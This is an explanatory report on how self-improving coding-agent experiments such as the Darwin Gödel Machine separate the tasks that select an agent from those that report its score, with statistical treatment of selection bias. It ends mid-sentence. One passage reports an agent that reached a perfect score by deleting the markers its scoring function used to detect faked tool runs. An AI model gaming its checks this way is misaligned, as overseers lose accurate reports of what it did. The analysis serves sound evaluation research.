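# How published self-improving agent experiments separate the data that select an agent from the data that report its score

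## The improvement loop and the three uses of benchmark tasks

In a self-improving agent experiment, researchers search for a better AI agent by having a language model, rather than a human engineer, write the changes. Most of these agents write software. Researchers give an agent a set of benchmark tasks, count how many it solves, have a model rewrite part of the agent, count again, and repeat this for dozens of rounds. Then they publish the scores of the starting agent and the final agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported a rise from 20% to 50% on a set of software-repair tasks after 80 rounds. How much such scores can prove depends on which tasks produced them and how else those tasks were used during the search.

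An agent of this sort has two parts. The base model is a pretrained language model that reads the task and decides what to do next. The harness is everything around the model: the code, the prompts, and the tools that let it open files or run commands. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the field into methods that retrain the model and methods that change only the harness (they prefer the word "scaffold", but note that "harness" is now common too). The experiments discussed here keep the base model frozen throughout, so any real gain over the starting agent, the unmodified version from which the search begins, has to come from the harness.

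### One round of the search

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey that classifies 108 methods, write one round as a short recursion. Let $A_t$ be the agent after $t$ rounds. Running it on tasks yields a record of its actions, $\tau_t$, and feedback on the outcome, $f_t$. An update mechanism $U$ turns these into a candidate:

$$\widetilde{A}_{t+1} = U(A_t, \tau_t, f_t)$$

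If the candidate passes some acceptance rule, then $A_{t+1} = \widetilde{A}_{t+1}$. Otherwise $A_{t+1} = A_t$ and the search tries again.

Benchmark tasks first enter the loop through $\tau_t$ and $f_t$. Each attempt at a task leaves a log of the files the agent opened, the commands it ran, the errors it hit and its final patch. The proposer, the model or agent that writes the next change, reads some of these logs to find something to fix. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent is its own proposer. In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), an earlier search, the proposer is a separate, unchanging "meta agent". The diagnostic set is the set of tasks whose logs, failures or tests the proposer sees.

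The acceptance rule also uses benchmark tasks. After the proposer changes the agent, for example by adding a tool or rewriting a prompt, the experimenters run the new version on the tasks and count its successes. The simplest searches keep one version and replace it whenever a new one scores higher. Others, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, keep an archive of many versions and choose which one to extend next, with higher scorers more likely to be chosen. An archive makes each decision less final, since a weak version can still have strong descendants. But scores still affect which versions are extended, and they usually determine which version the researchers return at the end. The tasks used to compute these scores are the selection set.

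Outside the improvement loop, the researchers publish a score for the version they chose, measured on a group of tasks called the reporting set. They usually print the starting agent's score on the same tasks beside it.

The loop does not require these three sets to differ, so a single task can belong to all of them. Imagine task 17, a bug in a plotting library. The starting agent fails it, and the log shows that the agent overwrote a whole file when it meant to change two lines. The proposer reads the log and writes a tool for editing by line number. The new version solves task 17, and that one extra success is enough to rank it above the other versions. The paper then counts task 17 among the successes in its headline percentage. The editing tool may well help on thousands of other bugs, but solving task 17 is poor evidence of that, because the proposer wrote the tool in response to that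 task and the version was selected for solving it.

These systems normally use task feedback to improve. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 99 of 108 methods use execution outcomes, such as test results, to construct or select updates, and 87 use records of the agent's actions. These counts don't show whether the same tasks also supply the published score. Zhou and colleagues single out the case in which the same tasks or test signals "generate trajectories, guide candidate selection, and report final performance". They write, "Repeated adaptation can then raise the score without producing a reusable improvement." In this report, selection leakage means the part of a reported gain that exists only because the reporting tasks also guided or chose the changes.

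### SWE-bench, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot

Three benchmarks recur in this literature. The first, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. An agent gets a real fault report or feature request and the project's code, and it succeeds if its patch passes the tests that go with the original developers' fix.

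SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. OpenAI released it after 93 software developers had screened 1,699 of the original problems for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Three developers labelled each problem, and one developer's serious objection was enough to exclude it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

Polyglot comes from aider (2024), an open-source coding assistant project, and consists of 225 exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust from the teaching site Exercism. The project had seven language models attempt all 697 exercises available in those languages and kept the ones that three or fewer solved. On the public leaderboard, a model that fails an exercise gets a second try after seeing the test results, according to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*.

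On SWE-bench, the agent does not see the grading tests while it works. This helps prevent it from writing a patch only to satisfy the tests, but gives much less protection against a search over versions of the agent. Such a search can choose between versions using only the number of passes, and after dozens of versions those counts contain a good deal of information about the tasks, even if no proposer has read the tests.

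### Fit, luck and memorised answers

A selection score can overstate an agent for two reasons, and they call for different checks.

One is fit to the particular tasks in the selection set. Suppose that six of 100 benchmark tasks come from the same date-handling library, and the agent fails all six because it runs the code in the wrong time zone. The proposer finds the cause in the logs and adds an instruction to set the time zone first. The agent then passes all six tasks and will keep passing them on reruns, but the instruction does almost nothing for software that doesn't handle dates. Fit can also arise when the proposer doesn't read logs. If a search tries enough blind edits, some will happen to suit the selection tasks, and the search will keep those.

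The other is luck. A language model normally samples its output at random, so the same agent solves a different number of tasks each time it runs; Zhang and colleagues caution that their own scores are noisy for this reason. Suppose a search produces 40 versions, none of them any better than the starting agent, and all of them would solve 30 tasks of 100 on average. On a single run each, the best of the 40 may well score 36. The rule that keeps the highest scorer will keep that one, and the experiment will show a gain of six points where there is none. (How large this effect gets depends on the number of versions and tasks, and statistics can predict it.)

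When the chosen agent is run again on the same tasks, a score that was high by luck falls back toward the agent's true average, but a score that was high because the search fitted the agent to those tasks stays high. Averaging several fresh runs of the final agent on those tasks therefore corrects for run-to-run luck but not for fit. Only tasks that played no part in the search expose both.

Contamination in the usual sense, where the base model saw the tasks or their published solutions during training, is a separate problem from these two. SWE-bench is an obvious candidate because its issues and fixes are on public web pages. When OpenAI released the Verified subset, it warned that large models were likely to be contaminated on the tasks. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommends a different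 one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks scores on the benchmark, now carries the label "Flawed".

Contamination happens before the search begins, and the starting and final agents share a base model. Memorised answers therefore raise both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes some of the effect. It probably doesn't remove all of it, because a better harness might help the model use a half-remembered fix that it previously failed to apply. Contamination can therefore make an absolute score such as 50% nearly meaningless while distorting the gain less. Selection leakage distorts the gain directly, because the search chose the final agent, but not the starting agent, using the same tasks that are used to measure the gain.

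The two problems also need different remedies. Setting aside half the benchmark does not help if the base model saw both halves in training. Using issues written after the model's training ended removes the memorised answers, and Jimenez and colleagues built their collection process so that others could keep adding new issues. But if a search uses those issues both to pick its winner and to report the winner's score, information from selection still leaks into the score. Zhou and colleagues make the same point when they write that for a self-evolving agent contamination "extends beyond pretraining overlap". From here on, a "held-out" task is therefore one that the search in question did not use for diagnosis or selection, whether or not the base model saw it in training.

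### One hundred tasks, divided three ways

In a hypothetical example, three teams run the same kind of search on a benchmark of 100 tasks and differ only in how they assign the tasks.

| Division | Diagnostic set | Selection set | Reporting set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool | 1–100 | 1–100 | 1–100 |
| Two-way split | 1–60 | 1–60 | 61–100 |
| Three-way split | 1–40 | 41–70 | 71–100 |

The team with one pool publishes a rise from 30 to 48 tasks. This shows that some version of the agent solved 48 of these tasks in at least one run. The 18-point gain is some mixture of general improvement, fit to these tasks and luck, which readers can't separate using the two published numbers. The gain may be real, since a good harness can easily add 18 points, but readers should expect a smaller gain on new tasks and can't tell how much smaller.

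The team with the two-way split lets its search use tasks 1 to 60 without restriction and, once the search ends, runs the starting agent and the final agent on the other 40. Suppose the starting agent solves 18 of the 60 (30%) and 14 of the 40 (35%), while the final agent solves 30 of the 60 (50%) and 18 of the 40 (45%). The final agent's score on the selection set exceeds its held-out score by 5 points, which is its inflation. The gain was 20 points on the selection set and 10 on the held-out tasks, so the overstatement is 10 points. The two measures differ because the held-out tasks happened to be somewhat easier, and the starting agent scored 5 points higher on them. If the team had run only the final agent on the 40 tasks, a reader would have seen only the 5-point gap and thought the problem half as large as it is.

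This reader can conclude much more. The final agent should solve about 45% of further tasks of the same sort, an expected gain of about 10 points. But the estimate is imprecise. With 40 tasks, the standard error of a 45% score is roughly 8 points, and the whole held-out gain is four tasks. The 40 tasks also stay held-out only as long as nobody acts on their results. If the team dislikes the result, adjusts the search and tries again until the score on the 40 tasks improves, it has manually turned its reporting set into a selection set.

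Where a team splits its tasks matters as much as whether it splits them. A team could show its proposer tasks 1 to 60 and use tasks 61 to 100 both to choose the winner and to report the winner's score. This is also a two-way split, and it keeps the proposer from tailoring edits to the tasks used for scoring. But the reported score is the same one used to choose the winner, so it still includes any luck that helped that agent win.

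In a three-way split, the proposer reads logs from 40 diagnostic tasks, another 30 tasks are used to select which versions to keep, and the last 30 are used only for the final score. Zhou and colleagues recommend this arrangement because they consider choosing among candidates part of the improvement process. Its main advantage over a two-way split is that the search is less likely to keep changes that help only on the diagnostic tasks. For example, an instruction written for six date-handling tasks in the diagnostic set would not raise the score on a selection set without such tasks. A two-way split would have kept that instruction, and the final score would have correctly shown that it did not help.

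The three-way split also helps explain why a gain shrinks on other tasks. Suppose the starting agent solves 30% of each set, and the final agent solves 55% of the diagnostic tasks, 50% of the selection tasks and 40% of the reporting tasks. The drop from 55% to 50% suggests that some edits were fitted to the logs, and the drop from 50% to 40% suggests that the winner's selection score was high partly by chance. This evidence is weak, because each of the smaller sets has only 30 tasks and a standard error of around 9 points. Teams with small or expensive benchmarks have reason to hesitate before splitting them into three.

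All of this assumes that the sets are independent, which a random split does not guarantee. SWE-bench draws on only 12 projects, so a random split will usually put issues from the same project on both sides, and an edit fitted to that project's conventions will raise the held-out score too. Zhou and colleagues advise separating tasks by project, date or type of defect wherever they share files or solution patterns. Without such separation, a held-out gain is good evidence of improvement on further issues from the same 12 projects, but weaker evidence of improvement on other projects.

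## Why the score that chose an agent overstates it

An agent's benchmark score is an estimate. If an agent would solve a proportion $p$ of all tasks of some sort, and researchers run it once on $n$ of them, its score will typically miss $p$ by about one standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an agent truly solves 40% of tasks, its score has a standard error of 6.3 points on 60 tasks and 3.5 points on 200. A single run of one agent is about as likely to score too high as too low, so the score is right on average. When a search keeps the highest of many scores, luck helps decide which version comes first, so the highest score tends to be too high.

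### The best of K equal versions

The overstatement is easiest to calculate when a search produces $K$ equally good versions whose scores have independent errors. The highest score then exceeds the true success rate by about $\kappa_K$ standard errors, where $\kappa_K$ is the expected value of the largest of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. $\kappa_K$ is 1.03 for four versions and 1.77 for sixteen.

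If 16 versions each truly solve 40% of tasks, the best score among them on 60 tasks will average about 51%, which is 11 points too high. On 200 tasks, the excess is about 6 points. (The Darwin Gödel Machine scores its versions on subsets of these two sizes.) The starting agent's score has no such bias, so the measured gain is overstated by the full excess.

| Equal versions, $K$ | $\kappa_K$ | Expected excess on 60 tasks | Expected excess on 200 tasks |
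|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 6.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 11.2 points | 6.1 points |
| 80 | 2.43 | 15.3 points | 8.4 points |

The excess grows slowly with the number of versions. On 60 tasks, going from 16 versions to 80 adds about 4 points. The excess also shrinks slowly with the number of tasks, since halving it takes four times as many tasks.

The idea is older than self-improving agents. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision maker who takes value estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. In machine learning, *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) showed that a criterion for choosing between models can be right on average and still mislead, because selection can overfit any variance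 in the criterion.

### Why real versions depart from the calculation

Versions of an agent normally attempt the same tasks, which makes their errors less independent than the calculation assumes. If every version always solves 18 of 60 tasks, never solves 30, and solves each of the other 12 half the time, the average score is still 40%. But luck affects only those 12 tasks, so the standard error from run to run falls from 6.3 points to 2.9, and the expected excess of the best of 16 versions falls from 11 points to about 5.

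Real benchmarks look somewhat like this. In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified agent three times on each of three sets of test tasks. The agent's results varied between runs on only 1 of 18 command-line tasks, 16 of 75 customer-service tasks and 22 of 120 business workflows. It either solved the other tasks in all three runs or failed them in all three.

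Real versions also differ in ability. If one version is far better than the rest, it will usually win because it is better, and its score needs little correction. Smith and Winkler's simulated figures, as corrected in 2007, still show that the expected disappointment falls as the true values of the alternatives move apart. Shared code has a similar effect to shared tasks. If ten of the sixteen versions are near-copies that fail on the same bugs, there are fewer than sixteen separate chances of a lucky score.

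These departures mostly reduce the excess. Fitting to the selection tasks can increase the excess, because it can raise every version's score before the search compares any of them. The best-of-$K$ figure does not account for this fit, so the overstatement in a real search can be larger or smaller than that figure.

Researchers can avoid some of the simplifications by simulating the search. Zhou, Peng and colleagues estimate how often the starting agent solves each task, then replay the search's acceptance rule on exact copies of that agent, so any gain in the replay comes from selection alone. A replay can include the real number of candidates, the uneven difficulty of the tasks, the rule for breaking ties and a low baseline. In several of the team's searches, the baseline was the starting agent's worst recorded run. Its other runs solved between one and five more tasks out of at most 30,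 so an unchanged copy of the agent could have achieved part of the reported gain.

### Hu and Tang's model

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula that accounts for shared tasks and unequal candidates. In each round of the loop it studies, a proposer writes $K$ candidates, which are scored on the same $n$ tasks as the current version, the incumbent. The highest-scoring candidate replaces the incumbent if it scored higher than the incumbent did.

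Candidate $k$ has a measured effect $\hat{\Delta}_k$, its score minus the incumbent's score on the $n$ tasks. It also has a true effect $\Delta_k$, the same difference over all tasks of that sort. The model relates them by

$$\hat{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k$$

Here $c$ is an error that all candidates in a round share. For example, if the $n$ tasks happen to suit the incumbent, every candidate looks worse by the same amount. The last term, $\eta_k$, is the error specific to candidate $k$.

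Hu and Tang assume that all these quantities are normally distributed and independent of one another. The true effects have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, so $\mu$ is negative if the proposer's edits do harm on average, and $s$ measures how much the candidates really differ. The shared error has mean zero and standard deviation $e_c$, and each candidate's own error has mean zero and standard deviation $e_\eta$. Two more symbols follow from these:

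$$\sigma_w = \sqrt{s^2 + e_\eta^2}, \qquad h_w^2 = \frac{s^2}{\sigma_w^2}$$

The first is the spread of measured effects within a round. The second is the fraction of the variance within a round that comes from real differences between candidates. For the candidate with the highest measured effect, the overstatement is its measured effect minus its true effect. On average this comes to

$$\text{expected overstatement} = (1 - h_w^2)\,\sigma_w \kappa_K + \mathbb{E}[c]$$

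The winner's expected measured lead over the average candidate in its round is $\sigma_w \kappa_K$. A fraction $h_w^2$ of that lead is real and the rest is luck, which gives the first term. The shared error shifts all the candidates' scores equally, so it can't affect which one wins, but it does affect the winner's measured lead over the incumbent. Its expected value $\mathbb{E}[c]$ therefore appears separately, and is zero on tasks that no earlier decision has used.

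If the candidates are all equally good, $s = 0$ and the formula reduces to $e_\eta \kappa_K$, which is the best-of-$K$ calculation with a better estimate of the error. If the candidates differ by much more than the noise, $h_w^2$ approaches 1 and the overstatement approaches zero.

The difference between two versions' scores has a smaller standard error when both run on the same tasks, because only tasks where their results differ contribute to it. Suppose a candidate and the incumbent disagree on 15% of tasks, with as many wins as losses. On 60 shared tasks, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.15/60}$, or 5 percentage points. It would be about 9 points for two agents that each succeed 40% of the time on separate sets of 60 tasks.

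In a hypothetical round of four candidates, the true spread $s$ is 3 points, the own error $e_\eta$ is 6 points, and the average true effect $\mu$ is −2 points, so $\sigma_w$ is 6.7 and $h_w^2$ is 0.2. The formula then implies that the winner's measured lead over its round is 6.9 points on average, of which only 1.4 are real. The winner appears to improve on the incumbent by about 4.9 points but actually makes the agent about 0.6 points worse. With four times as many tasks, $e_\eta$ falls to 3 points, and the winner appears to gain 2.4 points and really gains about 0.2. The larger task set brings the reported gain closer to the true gain and also leads to better candidates being selected.

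### What the assumptions exclude

The model assumes normally distributed effects, so it doesn't cover a proposer that mostly makes small changes and occasionally breaks the agent completely. With such a proposer, a few broken agents make $s$ large, and the scores then appear to distinguish candidates well even if they distinguish the best two poorly. The model also excludes rounds that mix one-line tweaks with complete rewrites, because it gives every candidate the same $\mu$ and $s$.

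In the model, each candidate's own error is independent of the others, equal in typical size and zero on average. Independence excludes near-duplicate candidates, whose errors would be correlated. Equal size excludes the common case in which an edit that changes many results has a noisier score than one that changes few. The zero average excludes edits fitted to the selection tasks, and Hu and Tang acknowledge that proposals based on failures in the selection set can adapt to that set. Agents whose results vary from run to run fit the model if $e_\eta$ includes the extra noise, though Hu and Tang tested it on written instructions for small language models, not on coding agents.

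The formula also describes the winner before the loop accepts or rejects it. Acceptance adds further bias, because a harmful edit is accepted only when measurement error makes it look like an improvement. Suppose a single edit lowers the true score by 5 points and the standard error is also 5 points. The loop will accept it about one time in six. In those cases, the error averages 1.53 standard errors, or 7.6 points, so the log shows an average gain of 2.6 points instead of a 5-point loss.

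One response is to accept the winner only if its measured gain exceeds a threshold above zero. For a single round with independent errors, Hu and Tang derive the best threshold as $-\mu e^2/s^2$, where $e$ is the standard error of a measured effect. This comes to 8 points in the four-candidate example. Accepting any positive gain is optimal only if proposals have zero effect on average. Using the rule requires knowing $\mu$, $s$ and $e$, and the rule does not account for how the current decision affects later rounds.

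Their third proposition covers a loop that can't make progress because every candidate is slightly harmful by the same amount. The loop draws a new selection set each round. If $p$ is now the probability that the loop accepts something in a given round, true performance falls by $|\mu|p$ per round while every accepted edit shows a gain. With four candidates, a true effect of −1 point each, an own error of 6 points and no shared error, $p$ is about 0.9. After 20 rounds, the log would list about 18 improvements, and the agent would be about 18 points worse. Writing more candidates per round raises $p$ and so speeds up the decline.

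### Reusing one selection set

Most searches score successive versions on the same selection set rather than drawing new tasks each round. The formula doesn't hold for these searches because the versions being compared depend on earlier scores from the selection tasks.

Statisticians study this as the problem of reusing holdout data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain that an analyst can easily correct for testing many hypotheses if the list was fixed in advance, but that such corrections fail once earlier results influence later tests. Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what each query reveals about the holdout data. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied competition leaderboards, where the error of the usual design can, in the worst case, grow with the square root of the number of submissions. They proposed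 releasing a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. They found little overfitting in the real competition they examined.

In a self-improvement loop, reusing tasks affects $\mathbb{E}[c]$ first. The error in a measured gain is the candidate's error minus the incumbent's. After a few rounds, the search has chosen the incumbent for scoring well on these same tasks, so the incumbent's error is probably positive, and every new comparison subtracts it.

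Suppose the incumbent would solve 42% of new tasks but scored 50% on the selection set. A candidate that would solve 46% of new tasks is better, but the search rejects it if it also scores 46% on the selection set. The search accepts it only if luck raises its selection score by more than 4 points. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in.

Whether the incumbent's inflated score blocks a better candidate depends on how much of the incumbent's error the candidate inherits. If the extra 8 points came from an instruction fitted to a few selection tasks, a candidate built from the incumbent will probably keep both the instruction and the 8 points. It would then score about 54% and replace the incumbent. If the 8 points came from a lucky run, the candidate doesn't inherit them, because its score comes from a separate run. Rerunning the incumbent each round would remove that part of the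 barrier, while a search that stores old scores keeps it.

Lock-in is still a hypothesis. In Hu and Tang's runs, changes accepted against an already selected incumbent overstated their gains by less than the fresh-task model predicts. This is consistent with lock-in, but Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause. It is also unclear whether lock-in would be bad overall. An incumbent with a lucky score blocks harmful edits as well as good ones, which could be a net benefit when most edits are harmful. Drawing fresh tasks every round removes this barrier and brings back the steady acceptance of harmful edits described above.

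A search can accumulate a large error in the final score even if each round overstates its gain only modestly. On a fixed selection set with stored scores, the measured gains of the accepted changes add up to the final score minus the starting score. The overstatements in those gains add up to the final agent's inflation minus the starting agent's.

### A second look at fresh tasks

Staged evaluation, which runs the promising versions on additional tasks, reduces the overstatement but does not remove it if the reported score pools all the tasks. In the example of 16 equal versions with a true success rate of 40%, the winner on the first 60 tasks scores about 51% on them. If the researchers then run it on 140 tasks that no version has attempted, its expected score on those is 40%, because its luck on the first 60 does not carry over. The score on the 140 tasks is therefore unbiased, but the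 pooled score on all 200 averages about 43% because it includes the first 60.

Suppose the search tests four versions on the 140 tasks and keeps the one that scores highest, which makes those tasks a selection set. The standard error on 140 tasks is 4.1 points, so the best of four equally good versions scores about 4.3 points above its true rate on average. An archive has the same effect more gradually. If one version reaches the second stage in each of 16 rounds, and the researchers finally return the version with the highest second-stage score, they have again picked the best of 16, with an expected excess of about 7 points.

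Running a winning agent again on the same tasks is a weaker check than running it on new ones, because it reduces the effect of run-to-run luck but not of overfitting to those tasks. Zhou, Peng and colleagues simulated a rule that accepts any candidate that outscores its parent in one run on a set of 9 to 30 tasks. The rule accepted 24 to 41% of candidates that were identical to their parents. Requiring the candidate to win a second run as well lowered that to between 6 and 17%, and the rule still kept 55 to 94% of edits that truly solved two more tasks.

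Hu and Tang test a stricter rule, which picks the best candidate on one half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. The second half is a fair check in the first round. By the tenth round, both halves have been used to select the incumbent, so neither is still an independent check.

If researchers run only the starting and final agents on a held-out reporting set, the measured gain will be right on average, however many versions the search tried. It may still be imprecise. If the two agents disagree on 15% of tasks, the gain measured on 64 reporting tasks has a standard error of almost 5 points, and reducing that to 1.5 points takes more than 600 tasks.

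## The Darwin Gödel Machine and its staged task subsets

The Darwin Gödel Machine's main result, a rise from 20.0% to 50.0%, comes from 200 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The search used the same 200 tasks to rank its versions by score and to find failures that suggested changes. Zhang and colleagues published no score for the other 300 tasks. On Polyglot, however, they ran the starting and final agents on the whole benchmark after the search ended, which allows a rough estimate of the gain on tasks not used to select the final agent.

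### Ten tasks, then 60, then 200

Zhang and colleagues used staged evaluation to save money. On SWE-bench Verified, each new version first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit a codebase. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140, for a total of 200. They set the 40% threshold as a rule of thumb after seeing how noisy the scores were in preliminary runs.

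The stages sample the benchmark's projects unevenly. Going by the task names in the paper's appendix, the first 10 tasks all come from Django, a web framework. The next 50 are half Django and half Sphinx, a documentation generator. The last 140 add tasks from Astropy, an astronomy library, but are still mostly Django. Zhang and colleagues based the first 60 tasks on SWE-bench-verified-mini, a small subset meant to represent the full benchmark. Those 60 may well represent the full benchmark's difficulty, but they come from only two of its 12 projects.

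| Tasks | Projects | Can supply logs for diagnosis | Role in selection | Count toward the 50.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 10 Django | Yes | Check of basic function, choice of parents | Yes |
| Next 50 | 25 Django, 25 Sphinx | Yes | Promotion to 200 tasks, choice of parents | Yes |
| Next 140 | 118 Django, 22 Astropy | Yes, if the parent attempted them | Choice of parents, final ranking | Yes |
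| Other 300 | Rest of the benchmark | No | None | No |

The 200 tasks don't seem to be unusually easy. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenHands, a human-designed coding agent, solved 53.0% of the full benchmark and 51.0% of the 200. That works out to about 54% of the other 300. But nobody chose OpenHands for its score on these 200 tasks, so its similar scores don't show that the Darwin Gödel Machine's final agent would also solve about half of the other 300.

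The final agent solved 100 of the 200 tasks, or 50.0%. The starting agent's 20.0% could be 40 of 200 or 12 of 60, and that score was too low for the staging rule to promote it to the remaining 140 tasks. Zhang and colleagues probably ran it on all 200 anyway. They report 23.0% for a weaker version of their search, which is 46 of 200 tasks but not a whole number out of 60.

A separate score for the 140 tasks would leave out any luck on the first 60, but Zhang and colleagues publish only the pooled score. Their code repository links to a folder with all the model outputs, so someone could probably calculate the separate score. The staging rule also sets a loose upper limit on it. To pass 40%, the final agent had to solve at least 25 of the 60 tasks, so it solved at most 75 of the 140, or 54%. If it solved 36 of the 60, it solved 64 of the 140, or 46%. The separate score still wouldn't be held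 out, because the search also used the 140 tasks to rank the versions that reached them.

### How scores steer the search

A version doesn't need a good score to enter the archive. It only has to run and still be able to edit a codebase. Scores matter when the search picks a parent, the version that it will modify next. Let $\alpha_i$ be the score of version $i$, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and let $n_i$ be the number of working children it already has. The probability of picking version $i$ is

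$$p_i = \frac{s_i h_i}{\sum_j s_j h_j}, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}}, \qquad h_i = \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

(The formula leaves out any version with a perfect score.)

The term $s_i$ rewards high scores. It is about 0.05 for a version that solves 20% of its tasks, 0.27 at 40% and 0.50 at 50%. If neither has children, a version at 50% is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one at 20%. The term $h_i$ spreads the search out by making a version less likely to be the next parent with each working child it has. A version at 50% with four working children has a weight of 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 of a childless version at 30%.

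A version that would solve 45% of tasks on average but scores 50% by luck gets about a third more weight than it should. This probably distorts the published number only slightly, because the version's children inherit its fit to the tasks but not its luck. If an edit helps with Django in particular, it raises $\alpha_i$, the search extends that version more often, and the edit spreads through the archive.

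Luck alone can't explain most of a 30-point gain. The best-of-$K$ calculation gives an excess of only about 8 points on 200 tasks even for 80 equally good versions, and only about 41 of the 80 versions in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. Zhang and colleagues also ran a search with no archive, which always modified its latest working version. It produced about 26 working versions and reached only 23.0%, so picking the best of a few dozen versions on these tasks doesn't automatically produce a large gain. This isn't a clean test of luck, because most of those versions may have been worse than the starting agent.

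Another comparison search, which reached 39.0%, kept the archive but always used the starting agent to write the changes, as ADAS does with its fixed meta agent. Selection probably inflates both this score and the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50.0%, so it inflates the 11-point difference between them less than the 30-point gain. It could still inflate the difference, because this search produced only about 26 working versions and so had fewer chances of a high score by luck.

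### What o1 learns from a failed task

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent writes its own code changes, but a separate model decides what to change. Zhang and colleagues used o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, for this diagnosis. For each change, o1 receives:

- the parent's code
- the log of a failed attempt
- the fault report the agent was trying to resolve
- the patch it produced
- the benchmark's private tests for that task
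- the results of running those tests

o1 uses these to summarise what went wrong, list possible improvements and pick one. It writes that improvement up as a feature request, which the agent implements by editing its own code.

The agent is therefore never given the private tests, either while it works on a benchmark task or while it modifies itself. But the request comes from a model that is given them. Suppose a private test checks that a function raises an error when its input is empty, and the agent's patch makes the function return nothing instead. Given that test, o1 might propose that the agent always write its own tests for empty inputs. This would be sensible in any software project, and the resulting code would contain nothing copied from the private test, but o1 would have chosen this proposal over other sensible ones because of what the test checked. Over many failures, such choices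 can fit an agent to what a benchmark's tests tend to check, without copying any of them.

The logs come from the parent's benchmark evaluation, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe excluding any tasks from diagnosis. If a parent has attempted all 200 tasks, the diagnosed failure can therefore come from the 140 as easily as from the 60. A typical run probably uses only a fraction of the tasks for diagnosis. The prompt has room for one failed task at a time, so a search that produces 80 versions draws on about 80 failures at most.

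### The defence against overfitting

Zhang and colleagues recognised that an agent could score well by hard-coding solutions to tests that o1 had seen. They told o1 that its proposal must not be specific to one fault report or project, and that tools should work on any GitHub repository. They also inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign that the agents had memorised or overfitted to particular private tests. They noted that the improvements often carried over to other base models and tasks, but this is a different kind of evidence and needs separate treatment.

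The instruction probably prevents the crudest overfitting, since o1 will rarely propose a special case for one Django bug when the prompt forbids it. But the search can still favour general-looking edits that happen to suit the selection tasks, because it chooses which versions to extend by their scores, and an edit that helps only in Django and Sphinx can score as well as one that helps everywhere.

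Manual inspection is good at finding cheating that leaves a visible trace in the code. Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, describes an example in its article *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. In an experiment separate from the benchmark runs, the team asked the system to stop agents from pretending to have run tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring function used to detect the pretence. The researchers noticed because the archive records every change. A hard-coded answer in the benchmark runs would be equally visible, which is some reassurance about those runs, but the example also confirms that the search will exploit a flaw in its score if it finds one.

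Changes that look like ordinary engineering can still fit an agent to its selection tasks. The published changes behind the final SWE-bench agent are mostly things a human engineer might add. They let the agent view part of a file, replace a piece of text without overwriting the rest, and compare several attempted solutions. One change checks each patch and makes the agent try again, up to three attempts in all, if the patch is empty or changes only test files. The check treats a file as a test if its path starts with "tests/" or "test_", or ends with "_test.py". This works for Django and Sphinx, which keep their tests in a top-level folder called "tests". Astropy keeps its tests in folders deep inside the package, so the check would treat a test file there as source code and accept the patch.

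This may have nothing to do with the benchmark, since many Python projects, including the agent's own code, use a top-level "tests" folder. Still, the edit works better in the two projects that supply the first 60 tasks than in some others, even though it looks completely general and a reviewer looking for memorised answers would find nothing to object to. The defence is therefore fairly convincing about hard-coded solutions but much less convincing about this subtler kind of fit. It also doesn't address luck, which a reviewer can't detect by reading an agent's code.

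### What a held-out check would have cost

Zhang and colleagues had good reason to search on small subsets, because scoring agents is expensive. One run of the search on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, and each of the two comparison searches cost about $10,000. Scoring one version on 60 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the base model in this run, cost about $350, or nearly $6 a task. At that price, scoring one version on all 500 tasks would cost about $2,900, and scoring all 41 working versions would cost about $120,000.

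Cost is a weaker reason for not having a separate reporting set, because only the starting and final agents need to attempt the reporting tasks. Running both on the 300 unused tasks would have cost about $3,500, or one sixth of the cost of the search. Zhang and colleagues note that their better agents used more computation per task, so the true figure might be higher, but it would still have been modest compared with the cost of the search.

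On Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues used a cheaper model, o3-mini, to solve the tasks. Running 60 tasks cost only about $5, so they could easily afford to run both agents on the full benchmark, and they did.

### The gain on the rest of Polyglot

The Polyglot search tests each version of the agent on 10 tasks, then on a random subset of 50 if it solves more than 40% of the first 10. On these 50 tasks, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, or from 7 tasks to 19. After the search, the starting agent scored 14.2% on the full benchmark and the final agent scored 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues report the more cautious full-benchmark figures in their abstract.

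The full-benchmark score still includes the 50 tasks that selected the winner. If the benchmark has 225 tasks, and both agents solved as many of the 50 when they ran again, subtraction gives their scores on the other 175:

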